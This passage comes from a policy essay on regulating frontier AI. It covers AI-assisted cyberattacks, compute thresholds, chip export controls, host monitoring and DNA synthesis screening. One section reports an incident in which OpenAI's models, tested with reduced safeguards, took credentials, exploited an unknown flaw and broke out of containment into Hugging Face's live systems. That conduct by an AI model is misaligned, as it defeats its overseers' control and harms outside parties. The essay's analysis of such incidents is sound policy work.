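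Investigators' evidence is also incomplete. They usually can't examine the computer that ran the model, so they may have to guess which model an attacker used. They are also more likely to notice clumsy attacks. The NCSC says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be stealthier. A careful spy who used an excellent model in private could avoid detection by both providers and investigators.

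It is also unclear whether the attacks since September would have happened without AI. Three weeks before the NCSC reported the rise, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports could be accurate if some criminals had switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Measuring how many attacks AI has added would require a count of all successful attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

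The pattern fits an older NCSC forecast for the period up to 2027. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the agency expected only highly capable states to build their own AI models for hacking. Everyone else would use off-the-shelf models, mostly to do more of what they already did.

### What defenders do with frontier models

The sceptics' second premise is that restrictions mainly hurt law-abiding users, especially defenders. Project Glasswing complicates this because it was designed to help defenders. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Guru and colleagues add that the project lets Anthropic study a model's hacking abilities and design safeguards before a wider release.

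It is hard to say how much safer Glasswing has made anyone. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the project behind the open-source operating system Linux had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with speeding up both finding and fixing flaws. But these totals include work by people and many AI tools, so they don't measure what Mythos contributed.

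*When AI leaves the lab* describes a smaller British project in which government defenders used AI models to look for weaknesses across nine public organisations for a month. They spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £1,400 per organisation, not counting staff time. The models could follow a weakness from one connected service to another, which traditional scanners can't do. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

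Defenders clearly benefit from good AI, but it is less clear that they need the newest model. When Anthropic tested the findings that had alarmed the White House in June, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. A team checking its own systems for forgotten passwords can probably do well with last year's model. A company that writes browsers has more use for the best model, since one undiscovered flaw could expose hundreds of millions of people.

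Developers have also made exceptions for defenders. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security specialists continue work that could serve attack or defence. According to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, OpenAI has given organisations such as British banks access to a specialist model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and expanded Daybreak, a programme that helps find and patch flaws in open-source software. These arrangements weaken the claim that a restriction must deprive defenders of AI tools. They are most useful to organisations that know the programmes exist and have staff who can use the models.

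### Hugging Face's defence

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to defend itself against OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.

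Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, The Decoder reports. So open models can be useful to defenders even against stronger models, at least at a company with plenty of AI engineers. Another advantage in an emergency is that no provider or government can suddenly withdraw them. The case does not show whether they worked as well as a frontier model would have, or how much of the work the engineers did themselves.

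No limit on foreign customers would have prevented this attack, because it came from inside an American developer. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it mainly as a failure to contain the models, and argue that policymakers focus too much on the terms of a model's release and too little on how people deploy it.

### What security teams lost in June

Much of the recorded disruption from the 18-day shutdown was commercial. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, the legal software company that sued over the order, had developers in Canada who could no longer use the models. Other executives worried about another shutdown. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of IO, said that businesses had rarely tested how they would cope without the models they depend on.

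These losses are real, but the second premise supports the third only if the shutdown also led to more successful attacks. For the shutdown to cause such an attack, defenders would have had to miss a flaw they would otherwise have found and fixed in those 18 days, and an attacker would have had to exploit it before they caught up. Defenders could also switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so their loss was the difference in capability between those models and the newest ones.

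For most teams, 18 days of that difference was probably a small loss, though it would have been larger for a team in the middle of a short project. An 18-day shutdown would have taken up more than half of the British government's month of testing, for example. A permanent restriction would do more harm than a brief one because undiscovered flaws would accumulate.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

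A small hospital or local council may have nobody who could use Mythos, even if Anthropic offered it. Its main difficulty is repairing flaws that other people have already found. When a software company publishes a fix, criminals rush to attack customers who have not installed it, and Anthropic has seen them use Claude to do this faster. A project like Glasswing can therefore make organisations that are slow to update less safe for a while, even though it protects those that update promptly.

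Installing every fix at once is risky too. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to have resulted partly from widespread patching of flaws found with AI. A large bank can test an update on spare machines first, but a clinic with one part-time technician must either install it untested or leave the flaw open.

Restricting a frontier model does almost no direct harm to such a clinic. The clinic may suffer indirectly if the company that makes its software loses access to the model and finds fewer flaws. Paying someone to install the clinic's updates would help it much more than giving it a licence for a better model.

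David Chismon, one of the NCSC officials who reported the autumn rise, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) likewise warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An obvious difference is that a defender's mistakes can disrupt its own systems. A hospital can't let an agent experiment on the computers that run its wards the way a criminal can let one fail repeatedly on somebody else's network.

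### How far ordinary good practice goes

The NCSC officials wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" they had seen. None of the weaknesses was new, and organisations could still patch most of them. Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that AI does not yet let attackers break into networks with sound basic security.

This weakens both the case for denying attackers a frontier model and the claim that defenders need the very best one. A gang that can break into an unpatched system with an old DeepSeek model has little to gain from Mythos, so keeping Mythos from it prevents few attacks. Most of the victims, meanwhile, would have been safe if they had installed updates and closed forgotten accounts. In the worked example's terms, attackers succeed at nearly the same rate with the frontier model as with the substitute, and that rate hardly changes when defenders lose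 the frontier model, so restricting the best models has little effect on attacks of this kind.

But the officials' claim has limits. Organisations have put off this sort of maintenance for decades, and another request from the NCSC will not get all of them to finish it. The agency can also count only the attacks it knows about.

Some of Anthropic's cases are harder to blame on poor maintenance. The Chinese-speaking group found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the hacktivist used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. Anthropic says that no operation in its report depended on an entirely novel technique, which can be true if these were new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. Even so, defenders cannot install a fix before it exists, though good practice can still limit the damage, for instance by making it difficult for an intruder to get from one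 system to the next.

The NCSC sounded more worried a week later. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. It came out on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results. Once attackers have models as good as the ones that broke into that network, careful maintenance will protect an organisation less than it does now, and the difference between a frontier model and a substitute will matter more to both attackers and defenders. Restricting such a model could then prevent attacks that an older open model can't carry out, as long as defenders have the restricted model and use the time to fix the flaws it finds. The restriction still wouldn't protect a clinic that an old model can break into in 90 minutes.

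## Regulating capability: thresholds, developers and computing power

The sceptics want governments to regulate dangerous capabilities or harmful uses rather than particular products. A capability rule needs a trigger to determine which models or developers the rule covers. It must also set duties, such as testing a model, adding safeguards, reporting incidents or delaying a release.

### From trigger to duty

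Rules usually apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training and so know in advance whether a rule will apply.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but Gomes notes that the developer can contest this. If the presumption stands, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold.

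California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and the developer's later changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers).

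Any developer above California's threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a model.

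*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later laws by having companies manage the risks and disclose how they do it, and having officials check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A test result is a more direct trigger than training compute, and Executive Order 14409 uses one for its voluntary review. But a developer can run the test only once it has a model, and a good test is hard to design. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that test triggers can also discourage testing,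 because a developer has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if discovering it brings new duties.

### How capable models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic presumably has at least one model above California's threshold, so it must still publish a safety framework, but the law doesn't require that framework to cover models below the threshold.

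Fixed thresholds become less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of six each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now, and would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the early example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at programming, although its training almost certainly took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better when they spend more computing time on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Some foreign models are also below the threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models at the time.

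Others besides the original developer can also make a model more dangerous very cheaply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is that the modification uses a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone can therefore publish a version without safeguards and have no duty under these rules to test it.

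Since June, Anthropic has proposed setting the threshold for large developers at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this is about 100 times below the level of the leading models and could burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, McCandlish published Anthropic's figures, which imply that the gap is less than tenfold for most of this year's Claude models. The burden also depends on which duties apply above the threshold. SB 53 already exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties, and a law with a lower threshold could do the same.

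Lowering the compute threshold would not close every gap. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident is also very narrow. In most cases it requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the law had applied to every model in OpenAI's test, it might not have required a report. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from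 California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general make rules, but the final version provides only for these recommendations to the legislature. If the legislature takes a year to act on each recommendation, the definitions will often be out of date.

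Developers have also discussed using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss the kind of training that made o1-mini so good at programming.

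### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by regulating the developer. In their example, the law applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. A government can look up a company's spending more easily than it can judge a new training method, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

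One objection to model-based rules is that nobody has settled how to count training compute. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute other models used to generate the training data. Companies could use the uncertainty to stay just below the threshold, and two states might count the same model's compute differently.

Their other objection is that some dangers don't come from any single model. An employee might leak a valuable training secret, or an insider might sabotage the company's security. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose accounts can become riskier overnight if the bank changes its procedures. A drug doesn't become riskier in that way after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs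 one product at a time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also have doubts about use-level rules. If training has made a model deceptive, its users probably can't detect this, and they may be its victims. Legislators also struggle to foresee how people will use a general-purpose technology, so they tend to write broad rules. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required assessments of AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, read literally, it might have required an employer to write an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media. This objection is strong against laws that try to supervise every important use of AI, but much weaker against a law that bans breaking into computers.

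The Hugging Face attack shows what a company-based rule could add. It began during a test inside OpenAI, before any customer was involved. A duty on the company to contain dangerous tests would have applied regardless of how much compute each model had used.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research between subsidiaries. This does not worry Ball and Ramakrishnan much, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and so few developers are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. They worry more about cheap but dangerous models. If a developer well behind the frontier can make a model that helps people build biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will not cover it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international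 coordination, so Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure.

A lower threshold would cover more developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would apply only to companies that spend both $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The bill could still miss a laboratory that saves money by distilling another developer's model.

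### When the developer is abroad

Capability rules are hard to enforce across borders for the same reason as product-level restrictions. California, like the EU, has little power over a laboratory with no assets or staff in its jurisdiction. The sceptics' objection to a domestic rule therefore holds unless developers in other countries follow similar rules, or the rule improves the safeguards on models that attackers would otherwise prefer.

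The second possibility is realistic, because many attackers have chosen Claude even though Anthropic can watch what they do. Requiring every American host to improve its monitoring and refusals would stop some of them. But attackers can leave when safeguards become too effective. In the earlier worked example, 100 attackers succeed 20% of the time with the frontier model. The next table assumes that they are all determined and use whichever model gives them the best chance.

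| Share of successful attacks the host would stop | Successes with no substitute | With a 15% substitute | With a 19% substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 | 19 |

Attackers switch to the substitute once the host stops more than 1 − *s*/*m* of their attacks, where *m* is the success rate with the frontier model and *s* is the rate with the substitute. This threshold is 25% for the weaker substitute and 5% for the better one. After attackers switch, further improvements to the host's safeguards have no effect on them.

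Against determined attackers, a capability rule can therefore achieve no more than a perfectly enforced ban on the same model. But it burdens defenders much less, because they keep the model, though they may face more refusals. It can also stop casual attackers who would not look for a substitute. The rule becomes less useful as substitutes improve, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on long attacks within five months.

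The first column of figures in the table shows why it matters whether China adopts similar rules. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI already require some developers to file with the government before they offer a model to the public. The requirement covers providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and they must also carry out a security assessment. The measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, incitement to subversion. They do not apply to services that the public in mainland China cannot use.

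The Chinese government therefore has a working procedure for checking models before their release, but it mainly serves other purposes. Whether a model is checked depends on who can use the service, not on how well the model can hack. Moonshot offers Kimi in China, yet K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. China could add tests for hacking or biological weapons to its filings without building a new system. It might have its own reasons to do so, since criminals can use an open model against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones. But a filing that covers only the hosted service would do little about copies of the weights abroad.

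Toh and Jain propose an international scheme with three tiers of access. Anyone could download simple models for learning. More capable models for research and business would require registration, with checks that became stricter as capability increased. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through a host that kept records and could cut off their access. A regulator would judge each system by its capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicated. Training compute could move a model up a tier but never down, so developers could not avoid stricter controls by training a model efficiently.

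They want national safety institutes to run the tiers and an international body to set the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. But the proposal lacks the incentive that supports internet standards, which companies follow because their products otherwise couldn't connect to everyone else's. A developer that ignored the top tier and published its weights would not be cut off in this way, and might gain customers whom other developers had turned away.

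### Chips as a physical chokepoint

Chip controls can affect a foreign developer that does not cooperate, because it needs hardware that few companies make. The controls slow the development of new models and do not require recalling models already released.

The smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up could have supplied enough computing power to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, provided that one buyer got all the chips and could connect them. If the chips cost $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 of them. Running together at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks, or 10²⁶ in about a year and a half.

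FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, doubts in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that buyers can train large models on smuggled chips. These chips tend to arrive in small, irregular batches, at high prices and without warranties, whereas training a large model requires steady access to matching hardware for weeks. FDD also treats the black market as proof that the controls work. High prices show that buyers can't get enough chips legally, but not how much the shortage holds back Chinese AI.

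Renting chips avoids most of these disadvantages. Chinese laboratories have been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By regulating the chips, the Commerce Department avoids much of the argument over whether using a computer remotely is an export.

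Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model from a laboratory starts five months behind the frontier, moving from a release every six months to one every twelve would increase the average lag of its newest model from about eight months to eleven. At the doubling time AISI measured for hacking tasks, those three extra months would widen the gap in task length by a factor of about 1.6.

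This would be a substantial delay, but Moonshot might not lose all its rented chips. The government may grant licences, some data centres may hide their customers, and the rule is less than three weeks old. Attackers can also use whichever open model is best, so slowing Moonshot does little to delay them if another developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, keeps publishing good models at its usual pace.

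Critics of chip controls say the controls push China to find substitutes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting to the shortage, and credits DeepSeek's progress to better use of memory and to computer-generated training data. More efficient methods make every later restriction on chips less effective. The study of the 2007 China Rule also found that affected firms applied for more patents after they lost access to American goods.

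FDD replies that China began a large fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency national policy in 2015, years before the main American controls. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they could still have accelerated it. FDD is more convincing about how hard it is to replace advanced chips. China still cannot reliably make some of the necessary equipment and memory, so its developers need more chips and more electricity to get the same result. China may need many years to build a full substitute for the best chips.

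The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and FDD says the aim was always to slow China down. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes a position between them, arguing that controls can gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. That share shows that the controls have not kept Chinese models from spreading, though downloads don't measure how good a model is or how much people use it.

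Inconsistent controls may be worse than either strict controls or none. Chatham House describes how the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China with a 25% tariff, while Congress considered a bill to make companies verify where their chips were. If the US government keeps changing its policy, Chinese companies can stock up while sales are legal and still have a strong reason to replace American chips before the next ban. The controls would then probably delay China less than consistent ones would.

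Chatham House proposes combining limits on the computing power available for training, limits on who may send large numbers of queries to a model, and identity checks for cloud customers, with allies adopting the same controls. Anyone trying to evade them would have to get past all three, and would find fewer countries with looser rules.

Gomes goes further and proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors could rely partly on chips that report what kind of work they are doing. He acknowledges that most chips already in use cannot do this. The United States and China would also have to let inspectors in, because they own most of the world's AI computing power.

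Inspection is easiest if dangerous models need enormous data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) argues that Anthropic's December figures are bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. If 10²⁶ operations or fewer can produce a frontier model, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic said only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Even so, inspectors would have the problem that Toner described with uranium, and would need to visit smaller and smaller sites each year to stop the same capability from spreading.

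## Regulating use: providers, offenders and physical bottlenecks

Rules about harmful uses apply regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model, so more efficient training does not undermine them. "Use-level regulation" covers four different measures. A government can punish offenders. It can require the companies that host models to check their customers and look for abuse. It can set conditions for using AI in risky settings such as lending or health insurance. It can also guard against the later steps of an attack, for example by screening DNA orders or getting people to patch their software. These measures put duties on different people, and borders hinder some measures much more than others.

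### Hosts as least-cost avoiders

The case for making hosts responsible comes from the economics of accidents. Suppose sparks from a railway set fire to crops. If the railway can prevent the fires by fitting a cheap guard to its engines, while farmers could prevent them only by leaving their fields empty, it makes sense to hold the railway responsible. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider".

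Stout thinks the companies that provide access to models may be in the railway's position. They can see accounts, payments, query patterns and signs that customers are connecting through relays. They also have some of the most advanced AI security tools. Stout warns that banning open models while tolerating insecure APIs would protect developers from the consequences of their own carelessness, and so give them less reason to improve.

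His example is distillation, which suits the argument unusually well. A laboratory distilling a model is easy to spot because of its heavy traffic, and the host loses business if the laboratory succeeds. An extortionist is harder to spot, and if he attacks a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital. Hosts therefore have less commercial reason to prevent attacks than to prevent distillation. This strengthens the case for a legal duty, but the duty can achieve only so much when attackers are hard to spot.

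Making hosts liable for some of the damage would give them a stronger incentive to prevent it, but a host that faced large claims might refuse many harmless requests to protect itself. In November 2026, a White House task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to a notice in Newsroom America.

A host that monitors use can act against criminals whom prosecutors can't reach. Anthropic, for example, can close the account of a criminal in a country that would never arrest him. But it can't do anything about a criminal who runs downloaded weights on his own machine.

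Stout wants to keep open models widely available because he doubts that a $200-a-month subscription can protect billions of devices. That is a good reason to keep them, but it leaves a large gap in his plan, because the monitoring he recommends would not cover attackers who run them privately. British officials reported in November that attackers were already using cheap open models.

### Customer checks also restrict access

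A host that checks its customers has to turn some of them away. Requiring a passport and a selfie excludes people who have no passport or don't want to hand over a copy. Reserving hacking tools for approved security specialists excludes beginners who might have become specialists. These rules restrict who may use a named product, though the host applies them one person at a time.

Product-level rules can work in the same way. When the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about a hundred named organisations, it used a customer check as the condition of an export control. That arrangement differed from the original order mainly in being more precise.

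Screening users individually can exclude far fewer innocent people than banning foreigners. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and half the users are foreign. A check that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else would stop 90 attackers and exclude 9,999 innocent people. Even if every attacker were foreign, a ban on foreigners would exclude 499,900 innocent people, about 50 times as many.

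Yet 99% of the customers it rejects are innocent, because attackers are so rare. A host therefore needs a quick way for rejected customers to appeal, and should probably apply the strictest checks only to the most dangerous abilities. The calculation assumes that attackers can't buy access from a reseller or use a stolen key, but many already do.

### Rules for risky settings

Some use-level laws regulate organisations that use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate large developers, argue that such laws can burden lawful users more than rules about models do. They count only five to ten American companies developing frontier systems. By contrast, the assessments in the Texas bill HB 1709 would have fallen on developers, distributors and every business, except small ones, that used AI for important decisions.

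These businesses would have had to answer technical questions about their AI systems that expert researchers might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to discourage some companies from using AI. At other companies, they expect senior managers to take over decisions about AI, although new technologies usually spread through experiments by more junior employees. Bills in at least a dozen states have included a similar framework.

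These are serious costs, and such rules do almost nothing to stop deliberate attacks, because extortionists will ignore requirements such as impact assessments. The rules are meant to protect people from careless or unfair uses of AI, such as a bank's faulty loan system. A narrower rule could improve security, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change an AI agent makes to a hospital's medication records.

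The objection is weaker against a rule on DNA suppliers. The rule would affect many scientists, but most of the work would fall on a couple of hundred companies.

### Two chains of harm

Someone who gets harmful advice from a model still has to act on it. A biological attack requires physical goods that somebody sells, but a cyberattacker can get most of what they need online.

| Stage | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
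|---|---|---|
| Advice | A host may refuse or notice; nobody monitors a private model | The same |
| Materials | Suppliers can check DNA orders and the people who place them | Mostly free software and stolen passwords, which are hard to control |
| Equipment | Sellers can check who buys specialised machines | Ordinary or rented computers; rental companies can close accounts |
| Execution | Difficult practical work in a laboratory | Work that an AI agent can partly or wholly do; patching and secure design can block it |
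| Aftermath | Vaccines and prepared hospitals limit the damage | Backups limit the damage, and police can seize servers or trace payments |

A DNA supplier doesn't need to know which model a customer consulted, so screening works equally well against someone who used Claude, a private copy of a Chinese model or a textbook. It also works against a trained biologist, who may gain more from AI than the novices in the February trial did.

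In cybersecurity, only the target's own defences, such as patches against known attacks, also work regardless of which model is used. But each patch protects one organisation and leaves the attacker free to try the next, while a DNA supplier that refuses an order may protect everyone at once.

### Why DNA, and what the rules require

IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed more than 200 places to interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and concluded in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that synthetic DNA is the best. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it. An order for DNA also reveals what the customer wants to make, unlike an order for pipettes. Gene-length pieces are difficult to make well, so only about 200 companies worldwide sell them.

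For most of the past two decades, American nucleic acid suppliers screened orders voluntarily. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared they screened, but officials never established a way to verify the declarations, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and verify their customers. They must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology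 (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. A newly certified machine must block any job that approved screening software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

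Its main weakness is that terrorists can avoid it by buying without federal money. NTI points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy protects against misuse by these buyers only if suppliers choose to screen all their customers. Many probably will, because federally funded scientists make up a large part of the American market and running two systems costs money, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen them.

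*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms that specialists made to the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found important parts vague and thought a determined attacker could still exploit the gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover the many synthesizers already in use. Scientists can also modify organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

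Congress could extend screening to every buyer. Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the Senate in January. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene-synthesis companies screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the combined bill early in its next term.

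The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the duty on another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, and responsible manufacturers have long complained about competing with companies that skip the checks.

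### How well screening works

Screening software is good at recognising known threats. NIST sent test sequences to the developers of several screening tools without revealing which were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements arose because one tool defined a dangerous sequence differently from the others.

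AI-designed proteins are harder to screen for. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organisations showed that AI could help people design harmful proteins that some screening tools missed. They then helped develop a software update that missed only 3% of them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* describes a later, harder test of four updated tools. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after more upgrades. This is encouraging, though developers will have to keep updating the tools as AI design improves.

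Companies have screened orders less reliably than their software can. In a 2024 test that Esvelt took part in, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA from which someone could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. The consortium called the test misleading, because its members had done the required checks and knew that the orders came from people connected with well-known MIT laboratories. A supplier might reasonably trust such customers more than strangers, but the result shows how much screening depends on the customer check. IFP says that later unpublished studies also found screening inadequate across the industry.

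There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented. IFP instead modelled how an attacker might behave. It found that screening by a few companies is almost useless, that the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60% of companies take part, and that about 80% participation is a good target.

A simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, explains much of this result. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at suppliers that use it, and an attacker can't tell which suppliers do. In the middle column, the first flagged order leads the police to him. In the last column, suppliers only refuse flagged orders, so he can try five suppliers.

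| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance of success if the first flagged order stops him | Chance of success if he can try five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% |

Refusing orders achieves little on its own until nearly all providers screen. Reporting suspicious orders helps much more, so the reporting requirement may be the most valuable part of the November policy. Real attempts are not independent, and the police will not follow up every report, so the true figures would probably fall between the two columns.

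The calculation fails if the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, since he will go to one of them. IFP therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. The November policy could create a similar problem, because researchers need some way to find out which suppliers are certified. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem, at least inside the United States.

Screening need not be much trouble for honest scientists. SecureDNA, a free system that checks encrypted orders, takes less time than most web pages do to load, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Checking customers costs more, and *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04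 to $1.18, with at least the accuracy of a human reviewer.

### DNA also crosses borders

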